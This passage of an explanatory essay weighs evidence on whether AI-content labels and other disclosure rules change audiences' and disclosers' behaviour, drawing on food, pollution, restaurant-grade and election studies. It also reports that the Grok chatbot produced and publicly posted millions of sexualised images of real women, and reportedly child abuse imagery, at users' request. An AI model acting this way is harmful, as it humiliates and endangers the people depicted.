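Platform data record real behavior, but they make it harder to isolate the label's effect. *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) examined a large video platform before and after it introduced an AI disclosure policy. To cancel out platform-wide trends, the study compared changes in engagement between video categories with a lot of AI content and those with little. In preliminary results, AI videos received fewer plays and likes after the policy began.

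But labeled AI videos received more engagement than unlabeled ones, whether the creator or the platform had added the label. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure eases viewers' distrust. Creators who disclose may also make better videos, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet dealt with such problems. The fall in plays may reflect changes in the platform's recommendations as well as viewers' choices.

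Experiments suggest that an AI label can itself reduce engagement. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that posts with an AI label drew less engagement than identical posts without one, and that the drop was much smaller when the label described the content as AI-enhanced rather than fully AI-generated.

Labels therefore probably change some behavior on platforms, in ways that hurt creators. But likes are a poor measure of protection from deception. Nobody is protected when viewers withhold likes from an AI-made landscape, and someone who doesn't click "like" on a forged confession may still believe it. None of these studies separates deceptive posts from harmless ones, so they can't show whether labels slow the spread of forgeries.

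### Calorie labels

Researchers have tested calorie labels on menus far more thoroughly than AI labels, and with real purchases. In 2025, Natasha Clarke and colleagues reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. They found that calorie labels reduced the calories in the food people selected by an average of 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. A 2018 Cochrane review had estimated a reduction of about 8%, but it relied on only a few lower-quality studies.

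The effect may be even harder to detect when a whole country adopts the labels. England made large restaurant chains display calories from April 2022. Megan Polden and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 6,500 customers before and after the change and found no significant fall in the calories they bought. The share who noticed calorie labels rose from about a sixth to about a third, so most still did not notice them. The study had no comparison group outside England, so another change over the same period could have hidden a small benefit.

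A calorie count has advantages over an AI label. It appears while people are choosing, it concerns something many of them care about, and a lower-calorie dish is usually on the same menu. If it changes the average choice by only 1.8%, a small AI label on a post that requires no decision is unlikely to have a much larger effect.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Labels can also do harm if they change how the person disclosing behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). In their experiment, estimators guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jars more closely, sent them suggestions. Estimators earned more for more accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The advisers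 with this conflict of interest were in two groups, and only one group's estimators were told about it.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by $2.67 more than those who did not. But advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the estimates were still $1.33 higher. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

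Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why the advisers exaggerated. Some may have done so to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply. Others may have felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned. The estimators did not know how much to subtract, and it is hard to ignore a number once you have seen it.

In experiments published in 2011, the same researchers again found that disclosure could lead advisers to give more biased advice and that recipients discounted this advice too little. Recipients did better when they could compare the biased advice directly with unbiased advice. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure helped more when recipients could also punish advisers.

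Disclosure can even increase the pressure to follow advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to take it, because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure weakened when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

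In a field experiment, Susannah Rose and colleagues (2021) sent about 1,900 patients letters before their medical appointments. Some of the letters disclosed payments the patient's doctor had received from industry. The disclosures improved patients' knowledge of these payments but did not significantly affect their trust or whether they kept their appointments. The experiment did not test whether the doctors' advice changed.

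### Whether AI disclosure has the same effects

Studies of AI have tested the audience's side of this problem. Some of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants knew a confession was fake but still relied on it, so they discounted it too little. There is no comparable standard for how much people should discount accurate AI messages, such as those in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, because AI authorship alone is not a reason to reject a sound argument.

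No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI label makes creators feel free to exaggerate, but it could. An activist might hesitate to post an invented massacre scene as a photograph but feel comfortable posting it with an AI label, because viewers have been told it is AI-generated. If many viewers missed the label or were influenced by the scene anyway, the label would have made the audience worse off. However, some creators may become more careful if a label draws attention to their work.

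Researchers could test this by asking people to illustrate a news story with an image generator. They would tell half the participants that their picture would carry an AI label, and the other half that it wouldn't. Independent judges could then rate how far each picture departs from the facts, and a second group of participants could read the story with the picture and answer questions about what happened. This would show whether labelled pictures were more exaggerated and whether viewers discounted them enough to offset the exaggeration.

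### When labels do change conduct

Some warnings change behavior far more than calorie counts do. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Firefox users heeded most malware warnings, which appeared before the page loaded and made it easy to leave the site. In Vance and colleagues' app experiment, students at first rejected most of the dangerous apps. They had clear instructions on which apps to reject and could install others instead.

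People saw these warnings before making a choice, knew what to do and had a good alternative. The warnings also concerned a direct risk to the reader, which probably helped. People see calorie labels before they order and usually have an alternative, but the labels don't include advice on what to order, which may be one reason their effect is so small.

An AI label on a social media post usually has none of these features. Viewers may not notice the label until they have watched the video, have no purchase or installation to cancel, and learn only that AI was involved. A warning about a cloned voice could be more useful because it could tell the person receiving the call to hang up and ring their relative on a number they already know before sending any money.

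A warning may reduce sharing most when it appears as someone presses the share button. In 2021, TikTok tested a label on videos whose claims fact-checkers could not verify, along with a prompt asking people who tried to share one whether they were sure. The company reported that sharing fell by 24% and likes by 7%. The warning was about unverified claims rather than AI, and the test does not separate the effect of the label from that of the prompt. Platforms could test the prompt on deepfakes by adding it to some labelled posts and not others, then comparing how often people share them.

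## How disclosure rules change those who must disclose

An AI label that most viewers ignore can still change the behavior of the companies and creators who must display it, if they expect even a few people to react. Suppose a bakery makes a profit of $1 million a year, and a new law requires it to print the salt content of its bread on the wrapper. If 2% of its customers read the figure and go elsewhere, the bakery loses about $20,000 a year, so a less salty recipe is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Customers who never read the wrapper would then get healthier bread too.

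Investors, journalists and regulators can exert the same pressure. Researchers have looked for this effect in pollution, drinking water, packaged food and restaurant hygiene, where they can measure what the disclosers do as well as how the public reacts.

### Toxic emissions

In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, the register that researchers later used to test Responsible Care. Manufacturing plants above a certain size must report each year how much of every listed chemical they release, but the law does not require them to release less. The EPA first published the figures in June 1989.

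Journalists and investors reacted at once to the pollution figures. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. Shareholders in the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million per company on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to reduce their emissions more than others in their industries. Pressure from investors may explain this, but those companies may also have had an unusually bad year, or a lot of waste that was cheap to eliminate, and might have improved more than their rivals anyway.

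It is unclear which readers of the register mattered most. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) suggests that investors may have expected fines and clean-up costs, feared a loss of customers, or concluded that the company had poor managers. Local pressure may also have mattered, since emissions fell more in states where more people belonged to environmental organisations. Corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched competitors' figures to see how their own company ranked. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) describes a "threat of coverage" that could lead plants to cut emissions before any article appears, and finds that plants with more newspapers nearby get more coverage of their emissions. Cohen warns against assuming that other disclosure programs will have the same effect without knowing how the register worked.

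Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, according to *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008). It is uncertain how much of this decline the register caused, because no comparable figures exist from before it began, and other environmental laws and voluntary programs were operating at the same time.

The figures are also open to doubt, since plants report their own emissions and few measure them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the monitor readings. The plants' figures for lead and nitric acid also did not follow Benford's law, a pattern found in many sets of real measurements, in which about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9.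 This suggests that the plants' estimates were inaccurate.

Some errors exaggerate pollution. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, tried to contact the 200 plants that appeared to create the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that replied, 29% said their figures contained errors. A Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing 5,556 pounds of chromium compounds in 2017, far more than it emitted. When EPA staff had asked about the plant's figures, the plant had told them the data were accurate.

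Even so, many of the reductions were probably real. In an audit by Natan and Miller, cited by Currie and Schmieder, changes in operations and production levels explained more than 90% of the reductions at plants whose reported releases had changed greatly. Reductions that existed only on paper would also not explain Currie and Schmieder's finding that babies in a county tended to be healthier when plants there reported lower releases, especially of chemicals known to harm development.

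But a company can cut its reported emissions without reducing the total harm. It might switch to chemicals that are not on the list or, as Cohen points out, turn a polluting division into a separate supplier.

### Drinking water

Households can rarely change their water supplier, so a utility has little reason to fear losing customers. Amendments to US drinking-water law in 1996 required utilities to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Larger utilities had to mail the report directly to customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimate that the reports led these larger utilities to reduce violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

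The pressure must have come from something other than lost sales, perhaps complaints, local politicians or the managers' own embarrassment. Preparing the report also makes managers look at their record. But the violations were already illegal, so the study shows only what publicity adds to an existing legal duty.

### Food recipes

Food labels can lead manufacturers to change their recipes even when consumers' diets don't clearly change. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) combined 60 intervention studies published between 1990 and 2014. Labels reduced people's intake of calories and fat but did not significantly change their sodium intake. Manufacturers still reduced the sodium in their products by about 9% and artificial trans fat by about 64%, although only a handful of studies measured these changes.

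Since June 2016, Chile has required a warning on the front of packaged food if its sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat exceeds a threshold. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied breakfast cereals, using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers and the nutrition tables of 94 products. The first thresholds were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams, and about 60% of cereals got at least one warning.

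Many manufacturers changed their recipes to bring cereals just under a threshold. Sugar concentration fell by 11.5% and calorie concentration by 2.8%. Manufacturers had good reason to act, because demand for cereals that shoppers had wrongly thought low in sugar and calories fell by 40% relative to unlabelled cereals. Demand for cereals that shoppers already knew to be sugary fell only slightly and soon recovered.

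Barahona and colleagues used an economic model to separate the effects of shoppers' choices and manufacturers' responses. If manufacturers had changed nothing, the warnings would have reduced sugar intake from cereal by 6.8%, and shoppers would have gained a benefit worth 1.1% of their spending on cereal. Allowing for price changes made this benefit 7% smaller, but allowing for recipe changes as well made it 70% larger than if manufacturers had changed nothing. Counting only the effects of shoppers' choices would therefore miss about two-fifths of the total benefit (0.7 / 1.7).

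The model also suggests that different thresholds are best for informing shoppers and for improving food. Under a stricter threshold, shoppers would learn less about how products differ, but manufacturers would have more reason to change their products, reducing sugar intake by a further 38%.

The response also depends on how hard a product is to change. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up across food categories, found that sugar intake fell by 9% and calorie intake by 6%, but that manufacturers changed recipes much more in some categories than in others. Evidence from elsewhere is also uneven, with 21 of the 39 studies reviewed in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* coming from Australia and New Zealand.

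### Restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades were long the best-known example of a label that worked. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a card after each inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others at first let owners decide.

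Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three results:

- Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3%) where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules.
- Compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by 1% at those with a C. Before the cards, revenue had not depended on hygiene scores.
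- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth about $13,000 more in annual sales than a B. The similar scores under voluntary display could reflect unravelling, since clean restaurants had a free and trusted way to prove their quality. But most cities made display compulsory within a year, and owners may have been preparing for that.

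Inspectors might have begun to mark more generously once a B grade cost a restaurant money, which would have raised scores even if kitchens were no cleaner. The hospital figures were crucial because they showed a fall in illness, which seemed to rule this out.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the hospital result but found that a salmonella outbreak explained it better. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities. The longer record showed that the outbreak, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, had struck the south of the state. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Cases peaked in 1994 and 1995 and were still falling when Los Angeles introduced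 its cards. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When the researchers ran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found the same "effect" there.

The original model also contained a technical error. Jin and Leslie had set out to estimate

effect = (change in food-borne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

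The second bracket is meant to remove changes in hospital use that have nothing to do with food. But outside Los Angeles, the model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend, when food-borne illness was actually falling and other digestive illness was rising. Ho and colleagues show how much this matters when the rest of Southern California is the comparison. On a logarithmic scale, food-borne admissions fell by 0.19 (about 17%) in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The effect is then

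(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 0.02, or effectively zero. The original model replaced both outside trends with their average, −0.05, and so produced an apparent reduction of 0.28 from the same data.

After correcting this error, the researchers still found some reduction when they used the whole of California as the comparison. The reduction disappeared when they also counted campylobacter, another common food-borne infection, which made the total less dependent on salmonella.

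In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, but Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. Spillovers are also hard to reconcile with salmonella falling faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles, so the end of the outbreak is the more convincing explanation. A small health benefit is still possible, since hospital admissions for food poisoning are too rare to reveal one reliably.

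Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores. Restaurants probably earned more with an A, so their owners had reason to want one. But without the fall in illness, the higher scores are much weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner.

Evidence from other cities also casts doubt on restaurant grading. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho, who later led the reanalysis, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. New York's grades varied more, but a restaurant's score one year was a poor predictor of how clean it would be later. Ho found no discernible fall in illness after New York introduced grades, and disputes over grades took up time that inspectors could have spent on more serious hazards.

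These findings especially weaken the optimistic account of disclosure, because Fung, Graham and Weil had used restaurant grades as their model of a well-designed label. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that disclosure generally fails, had treated the grades as an exception.

Customers do seem to respond to hygiene information when they see it while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a test in San Francisco with the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and an alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, although this result too depends on inspectors' scores.

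### What the stronger cases have in common

In the cases with the best evidence, companies disclose the amount of harm or something close to it. To report lower emissions, a plant has to release less, unless it cheats or shifts the pollution elsewhere. In these cases, someone can also measure the harm, as when a laboratory tests the sugar in cereal, and the company can afford to reduce it.

| Disclosure | What it reveals | How the discloser can improve the result | Main weakness |
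|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Amount of each toxic chemical released | Release less | Plants estimate their own figures |
| Drinking-water reports | Contaminants and violations | Treat the water better | The evidence comes from one state |
| Chilean food warnings | Nutrients above a threshold | Change the recipe | Improvements beyond the threshold earn nothing |
| Restaurant grades | Inspectors' view of hygiene | Clean the kitchen | Inspectors may be lenient or inconsistent |
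| AI labels | Whether AI made or altered the content | Stop using AI, or hide it | AI use is not itself a harm |

AI labels fit this pattern poorly. Using less AI in a video does not make it more truthful, whereas a sugary cereal becomes healthier when it has less sugar. An advertiser who photographs a misleadingly large burger instead of generating the image with AI avoids the label but still deceives customers. AI use is also harder to check than sugar, because marks can disappear and detectors make mistakes.

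### A creator's options

The disclosure condition given earlier compared labelling with silence. A creator can also avoid the label by doing the work without AI, at an extra cost M. A creator who cares only about income will choose the cheapest of three options:

- label the work and lose L in audience
- hide the use of AI, at an expected cost of q(F + R)
- do without AI, at a cost of M

With the same assumed values as before, labelling costs 100 and hiding has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. A creator for whom doing without AI costs 30 does that, while a second creator, for whom it costs 200, hides the AI. If a new law raises the chance of detection to 0.15, the expected cost of hiding rises to 150, so the second creator labels the work and the first still does without AI.

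Making content more honest does not by itself reduce any of these burdens. If every AI image needs a label, a creator who turns a forged news photograph into an accurate illustration still has to label it. Rules that cover only realistic content give creators slightly more reason to be honest. An advertiser can avoid the EU's deepfake label by making a picture that nobody would take for real, which also makes it less deceptive. But under a platform rule that covers all realistic AI content, an honest reconstruction of a historical event needs the same label as a forgery.

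In the Chilean results, warnings hurt a cereal most when shoppers had been wrong about it. This suggests that an AI label may do little harm to an obvious fantasy scene and a great deal to a picture that viewers take for a photograph. The makers of realistic pictures would then have the strongest reason to change their work, but also the strongest reason to hide the AI. Unlike a cereal manufacturer, who cannot hide sugar from a laboratory test, a creator may be able to strip the mark from a file.

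Exemptions can have the same effect as Chile's thresholds. EU law does not require AI providers to mark output from tools that only assist with standard editing, so some creators may keep to light edits. The exemption makes sense for edits like removing dust from a picture, but a small edit can deceive as badly as a wholly synthetic scene, for example by changing one number in a photograph of a bank statement.

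### What creators have done so far

Direct evidence on how creators respond to labelling rules is scarce. Academic journals provide the clearest comparison, and the disclosure policies that He and Bu examined had no visible effect on how much authors used AI. However, journals rarely check, so this finding applies to settings where people risk almost nothing by hiding their AI use.

Game developers have disclosed AI use more often than journal authors. Since January 2024, Valve has required developers who sell through its online store, Steam, to declare AI-generated content, and it shows their answers to buyers. In July 2025, the analysis firm Totally Human Media found declarations on 7,818 games, about 7% of the store's catalogue, and on nearly a fifth of the games released that year. Many developers evidently will admit to using AI when they have to answer a direct question about it. But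 the count cannot show how many hid their use of AI, or how many hired an artist instead to avoid the declaration.

Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a stock image marketplace that began to accept AI images. They found that the total number of images rose sharply while the number made without AI fell. Sellers there were responding to permission to sell AI work rather than a requirement to label it. Li and colleagues did study a disclosure policy, for video, but they measured plays and likes, which reveal more about audiences than about what creators chose to make.

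China's rules should provide the best test, because they apply to both AI services and platforms and took effect on a known date, 1 September 2025. Researchers do not seem to have published any comparison of what creators there posted before and after that date. Such a study would need an independent estimate of how much content was AI-made, because a fall in labelled posts could mean that creators were using less AI or that they were hiding more of it. It would also need to check how much of the AI-made content was misleading.

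### Disclosures that would fit the pattern better

A more promising approach would be to make platforms disclose how well they label AI content. A regulator could publish the share of deepfakes on each large platform that carry no label. This figure is more closely related to the harm than AI use is, and platforms can lower it by reading more marks, building better detectors and displaying labels more prominently. Investors, journalists and advertisers could compare platforms even if ordinary users never looked at the figures.

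Most platforms labelled a larger share of test posts after Indicator published the poor results of its first test in October 2025. The increase resembles the response to the pollution register, and publicity may have contributed to it, but the EU's approaching labelling duties could also explain it.

Reliable rankings would need much larger samples than the 125 posts per platform in the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. To estimate a platform's labelling rate to within five percentage points, if the true rate is about 33%, an auditor would need a random sample of about

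1.96² × 0.33 × 0.67 / 0.05² = 340 deepfakes

Deepfakes made up 15% of the posts in that audit, so the auditor would have to examine nearly 2,300 similar posts per platform. That is a lot of work for three researchers but not for a regulator.

The older schemes also suggest some safeguards. An outside auditor should do the measuring, not the platform, given the errors in self-reported pollution figures. The auditor should publish how often real photographs get an AI label. Changing the test files regularly would make it harder for platforms to prepare only for the test. The auditor should report how many views unlabelled deepfakes received as well as how many were posted, since one popular forgery can do more damage than many that few people see.

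Even this rate would measure harm imperfectly, because it would give a harmless realistic video the same weight as a forged confession, and because a labelled forgery can still influence people who see it. A regulator could separately count deepfakes that impersonate real people or accompany false claims, but auditors would disagree more often about which posts to include.

AI providers could publish a similar figure for their own tools by reporting the share of output whose mark survives common steps such as cropping, compression and screenshots. An outside laboratory could measure this share using the same test files for every company. Providers could raise it by making their marks more robust, but not just by persuading creators to disclose more.

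## Whether labels deter deception and abuse

An advertiser may respond to a labelling rule by hiring a photographer instead of using AI images, but a fraudster who clones a voice is already breaking the law and has no reason to obey the rule. Labels and marks can still reduce misuse if they make deception less likely to succeed, easier to trace or more expensive. How much they can reduce it depends on what the deceiver needs from the audience.

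### What each kind of misuse depends on

Fraud and impersonation work only if the victim believes them, so a label that reached the victim in time would be very effective. Someone who knows that the voice asking for money is a clone won't pay. But the fraudster won't add a label, and a phone call may not pass through any system that checks for marks and displays a notice. Marks are more promising against fraudulent advertisements, because a platform handles each one before publishing it. The platform could hold back an advertisement if it contains marked synthetic video of a celebrity recommending an investment.

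Political deception can work by creating false beliefs or by creating doubt. A forged confession works only if voters give it some weight, and many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants did so even when they accepted a warning that the video was fake. Spreading doubt takes less effort, because nobody has to forge anything. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful coup. AI labels can't settle such a dispute, because a video without a label could be real or an unmarked fake.

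Sexual deepfakes do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in real photographs. Grok posted the results from its own public account, so anyone who saw the original posts could tell that AI had made them. One victim, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, called it an "assault" and described wanting to hide, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) argues that such images are so easy to make that they pose a constant threat, which discourages even women who haven't been targeted from taking part online. A label might stop an employer from thinking the picture is real, but it doesn't remove the humiliation or the threat.

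People who mass-produce low-quality AI content gain followers and advertising income from attention alone, so a label affects them only if it makes people watch less. TV Technology's *Study* describes an industry test on 900 Americans in which none of four label designs lowered any measure of an advertisement's performance. The advertisements were well made, so the result may not apply to careless content, and the Copenhagen research found that labels reduced engagement on social media. With machine-readable marks, platforms could recommend marked content less often or stop paying its makers, whether or not viewers read a label.

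### Why deceivers leave the label off

Labelling rules give people who intend to deceive almost no reason to label their content, and these people can choose a tool that leaves no mark or remove the mark afterwards. The rules therefore mainly affect honest users, who comply and bear whatever loss of trust the label brings.

Marks can look like a better deterrent than they are when forgers switch to tools that don't add them. Suppose that people make 100 forgeries a week, 80 of them with tools that mark their output, and that the marks survive on 60% of those. A platform that starts checking for marks will find 48 forgeries and miss 52. Suppose that forgers then keep making 40 of the 80 with marking tools, switch to unmarked tools for 30, and stop making the other 10. The platform now finds only 24 (40 × 0.6), half as many as before, but people still make 90 forgeries a week, and the check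 misses 66 of them.

In this example, checking is still worthwhile because without it all 100 forgeries would have gone undetected. But the number of marked forgeries is a poor measure of deterrence, since it falls both when people stop deceiving and when they switch to tools that don't mark their output. An evaluation would need to estimate all forgeries, including unmarked ones.

### What default marks can catch

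The best argument for marking AI content by default is that many deceivers are careless. A person who makes a fake picture on impulse will probably use a popular app and may not know that it adds a watermark. This seems to be why fact-checkers could identify the fake pictures of Mitch McConnell and the British home secretary. A platform that detects such a mark can label the picture, remove it if it breaks the rules, and look for copies. To avoid this, people have to find another tool or learn to remove the mark, and some won't bother.

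The argument is stronger if mainstream tools produce much of the harmful material, and the Grok case shows that they can produce a great deal. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted sexualised images of men and children, estimated just over three million. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Images are much quicker to make than videos, but the difference suggests that an easy tool with a built-in audience can greatly increase the amount of such material.

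Even people who try to hide may use a mainstream AI tool. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that analysts found criminal imagery of children that appeared to come from Grok, after users of a dark web forum boasted of using the tool.

These figures count images rather than marks, so they don't show how much of the material a detector would have recognised. They also come from an unusually visible source, since researchers can count what a public account posts but not what people make privately with other software. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, so the share of all harmful material that comes from mainstream tools is unknown.

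A watermark may show which company's model made a picture, but identifying the person who used it usually requires the company's account records. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* recommends clear penalties for repeat offenders and, where the law covers the images, reporting identified users to the authorities. Users who expect this have a reason to stop even if no viewer notices a label. This deterrent works only on people who can be traced through an account or payment.

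### Disclaimers on political advertisements

About half of US states regulate deceptive AI content in elections, most of them by requiring a disclaimer. Disclaimers ought to work better in elections than against most other kinds of misuse, because a candidate, unlike a fraudster, is publicly known, has a reputation to protect, and can expect opponents to report violations.

In 2024, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested two of the required disclaimers, Michigan's and Florida's, on advertisements for invented candidates for county office. More than 1,000 people took part, according to Slashdot. Each participant saw two advertisements, with one of the disclaimers or none. The Michigan disclaimer states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. The Florida disclaimer states only that generative AI created the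 video in whole or in part.

The disclaimers hurt the candidates who complied. Participants rated them as less trustworthy and less appealing, and said they would be more likely to flag or report the ad, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The effect was similar whether the use of AI was deceptive or harmless. Brennen told Marketplace that the effects were small, partly because many viewers didn't notice the disclaimer (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024).

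Participants gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and those with no stated party, but not to candidates from the opposing party, whom they already rated poorly. The penalty may matter more than its size suggests because, as Brennen pointed out, political advertisements rarely change whom people vote for but can affect turnout and fundraising among a candidate's own supporters.

When an attack ad had no disclaimer, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. With a disclaimer, they thought less of the attacker but no better of the target, a result the researchers had not predicted. A disclaimer may therefore discourage a campaign from using AI in an attack, but it doesn't repair the damage to the target if the campaign goes ahead. An anonymous supporter who posts the same video without a disclaimer avoids the penalty.

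Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a test by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association. The test used two versions of an advertisement for an invented mayoral candidate, one that used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions and one that contained no AI. Viewers' approval dropped sharply when a disclaimer appeared, and they became more mistrustful even when the advertisement contained no AI. Many missed the disclaimer when it was in small type. Consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers are harmful, but the result agrees with the university experiment, in which participants also penalized harmless uses of AI.

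Campaigns therefore have good reason not to disclose ordinary uses of AI, and a law that covers only deceptive uses gives them another. A campaign that applies Michigan's wording admits that it has shown something that never happened. Few campaigns would choose to do that, so they would probably drop the video, dispute that it is deceptive, or let somebody else post it. Brennen's participants gave the least support to labeling only deceptive uses, and more to disclaimers on all AI use in political advertisements and to a ban on deceptive uses.

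### Election laws before and after

American states passed their election laws at different times, so researchers can compare campaigns before and after the laws passed. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) compiled a list of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025 and ran detectors on the websites, X posts and emails they could find. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. The researchers found only one statement about AI on all the campaign websites, and no disclosure by the candidate or the platform in a sample of 505 X posts with flagged images.

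This nondisclosure was mostly legal. Nearly all the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Some of the flagged images may also have been real. When the researchers tested their detector on 170 AI-made images and 170 real ones, it wrongly flagged about 18 of the real ones, or roughly 10%. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, so many of those flags could be false alarms.

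Gueorguieva and colleagues found that disclosure laws made no detectable difference overall to how much AI content candidates used. They compared candidates running after their state's law took effect with earlier candidates in that state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI under a law, while candidates for state and municipal office showed no clear change. A weaker comparison, adjusted for factors such as party and funding, found slightly more AI content from candidates in states with disclosure laws than from those in states without one, but that could be because states pass such laws where campaigns already use more AI.

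The researchers caution that the federal result doesn't show that the laws changed anyone's behavior. The result could be due to chance, since three separate comparisons would have about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one statistically significant result even if the laws had no effect. But the study also can't show that the laws failed, because it measured all AI content, and a law that stopped a few damaging deepfakes would barely have changed the total.

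Counts of fraud or deepfake complaints would measure the harm more directly but would be hard to interpret for other reasons. Complaints rise as AI tools spread and as more people learn where to report abuse. Governments also tend to introduce labelling duties alongside other rules. India, for example, introduced its labels together with a three-hour deadline for removing unlawful content, so faster removal could explain a fall in complaints there.

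The effect on elections is harder to judge. In *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) argue that data on AI in campaigns are too limited for firm conclusions, partly because political advertisers disclose little. Researchers can therefore attribute little or no reduction in misuse to labels so far.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

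Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. Politicians made similar claims before generative AI was common. In 2017, the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of his derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine.

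Schiff and her co-authors measured the dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician's offensive remark. In most experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. Some versions of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents.

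The two versions of the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations when used against written reports. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claim failed against video in three of four tests. The exception was a version that blamed opponents, tested just after the November 2022 elections.

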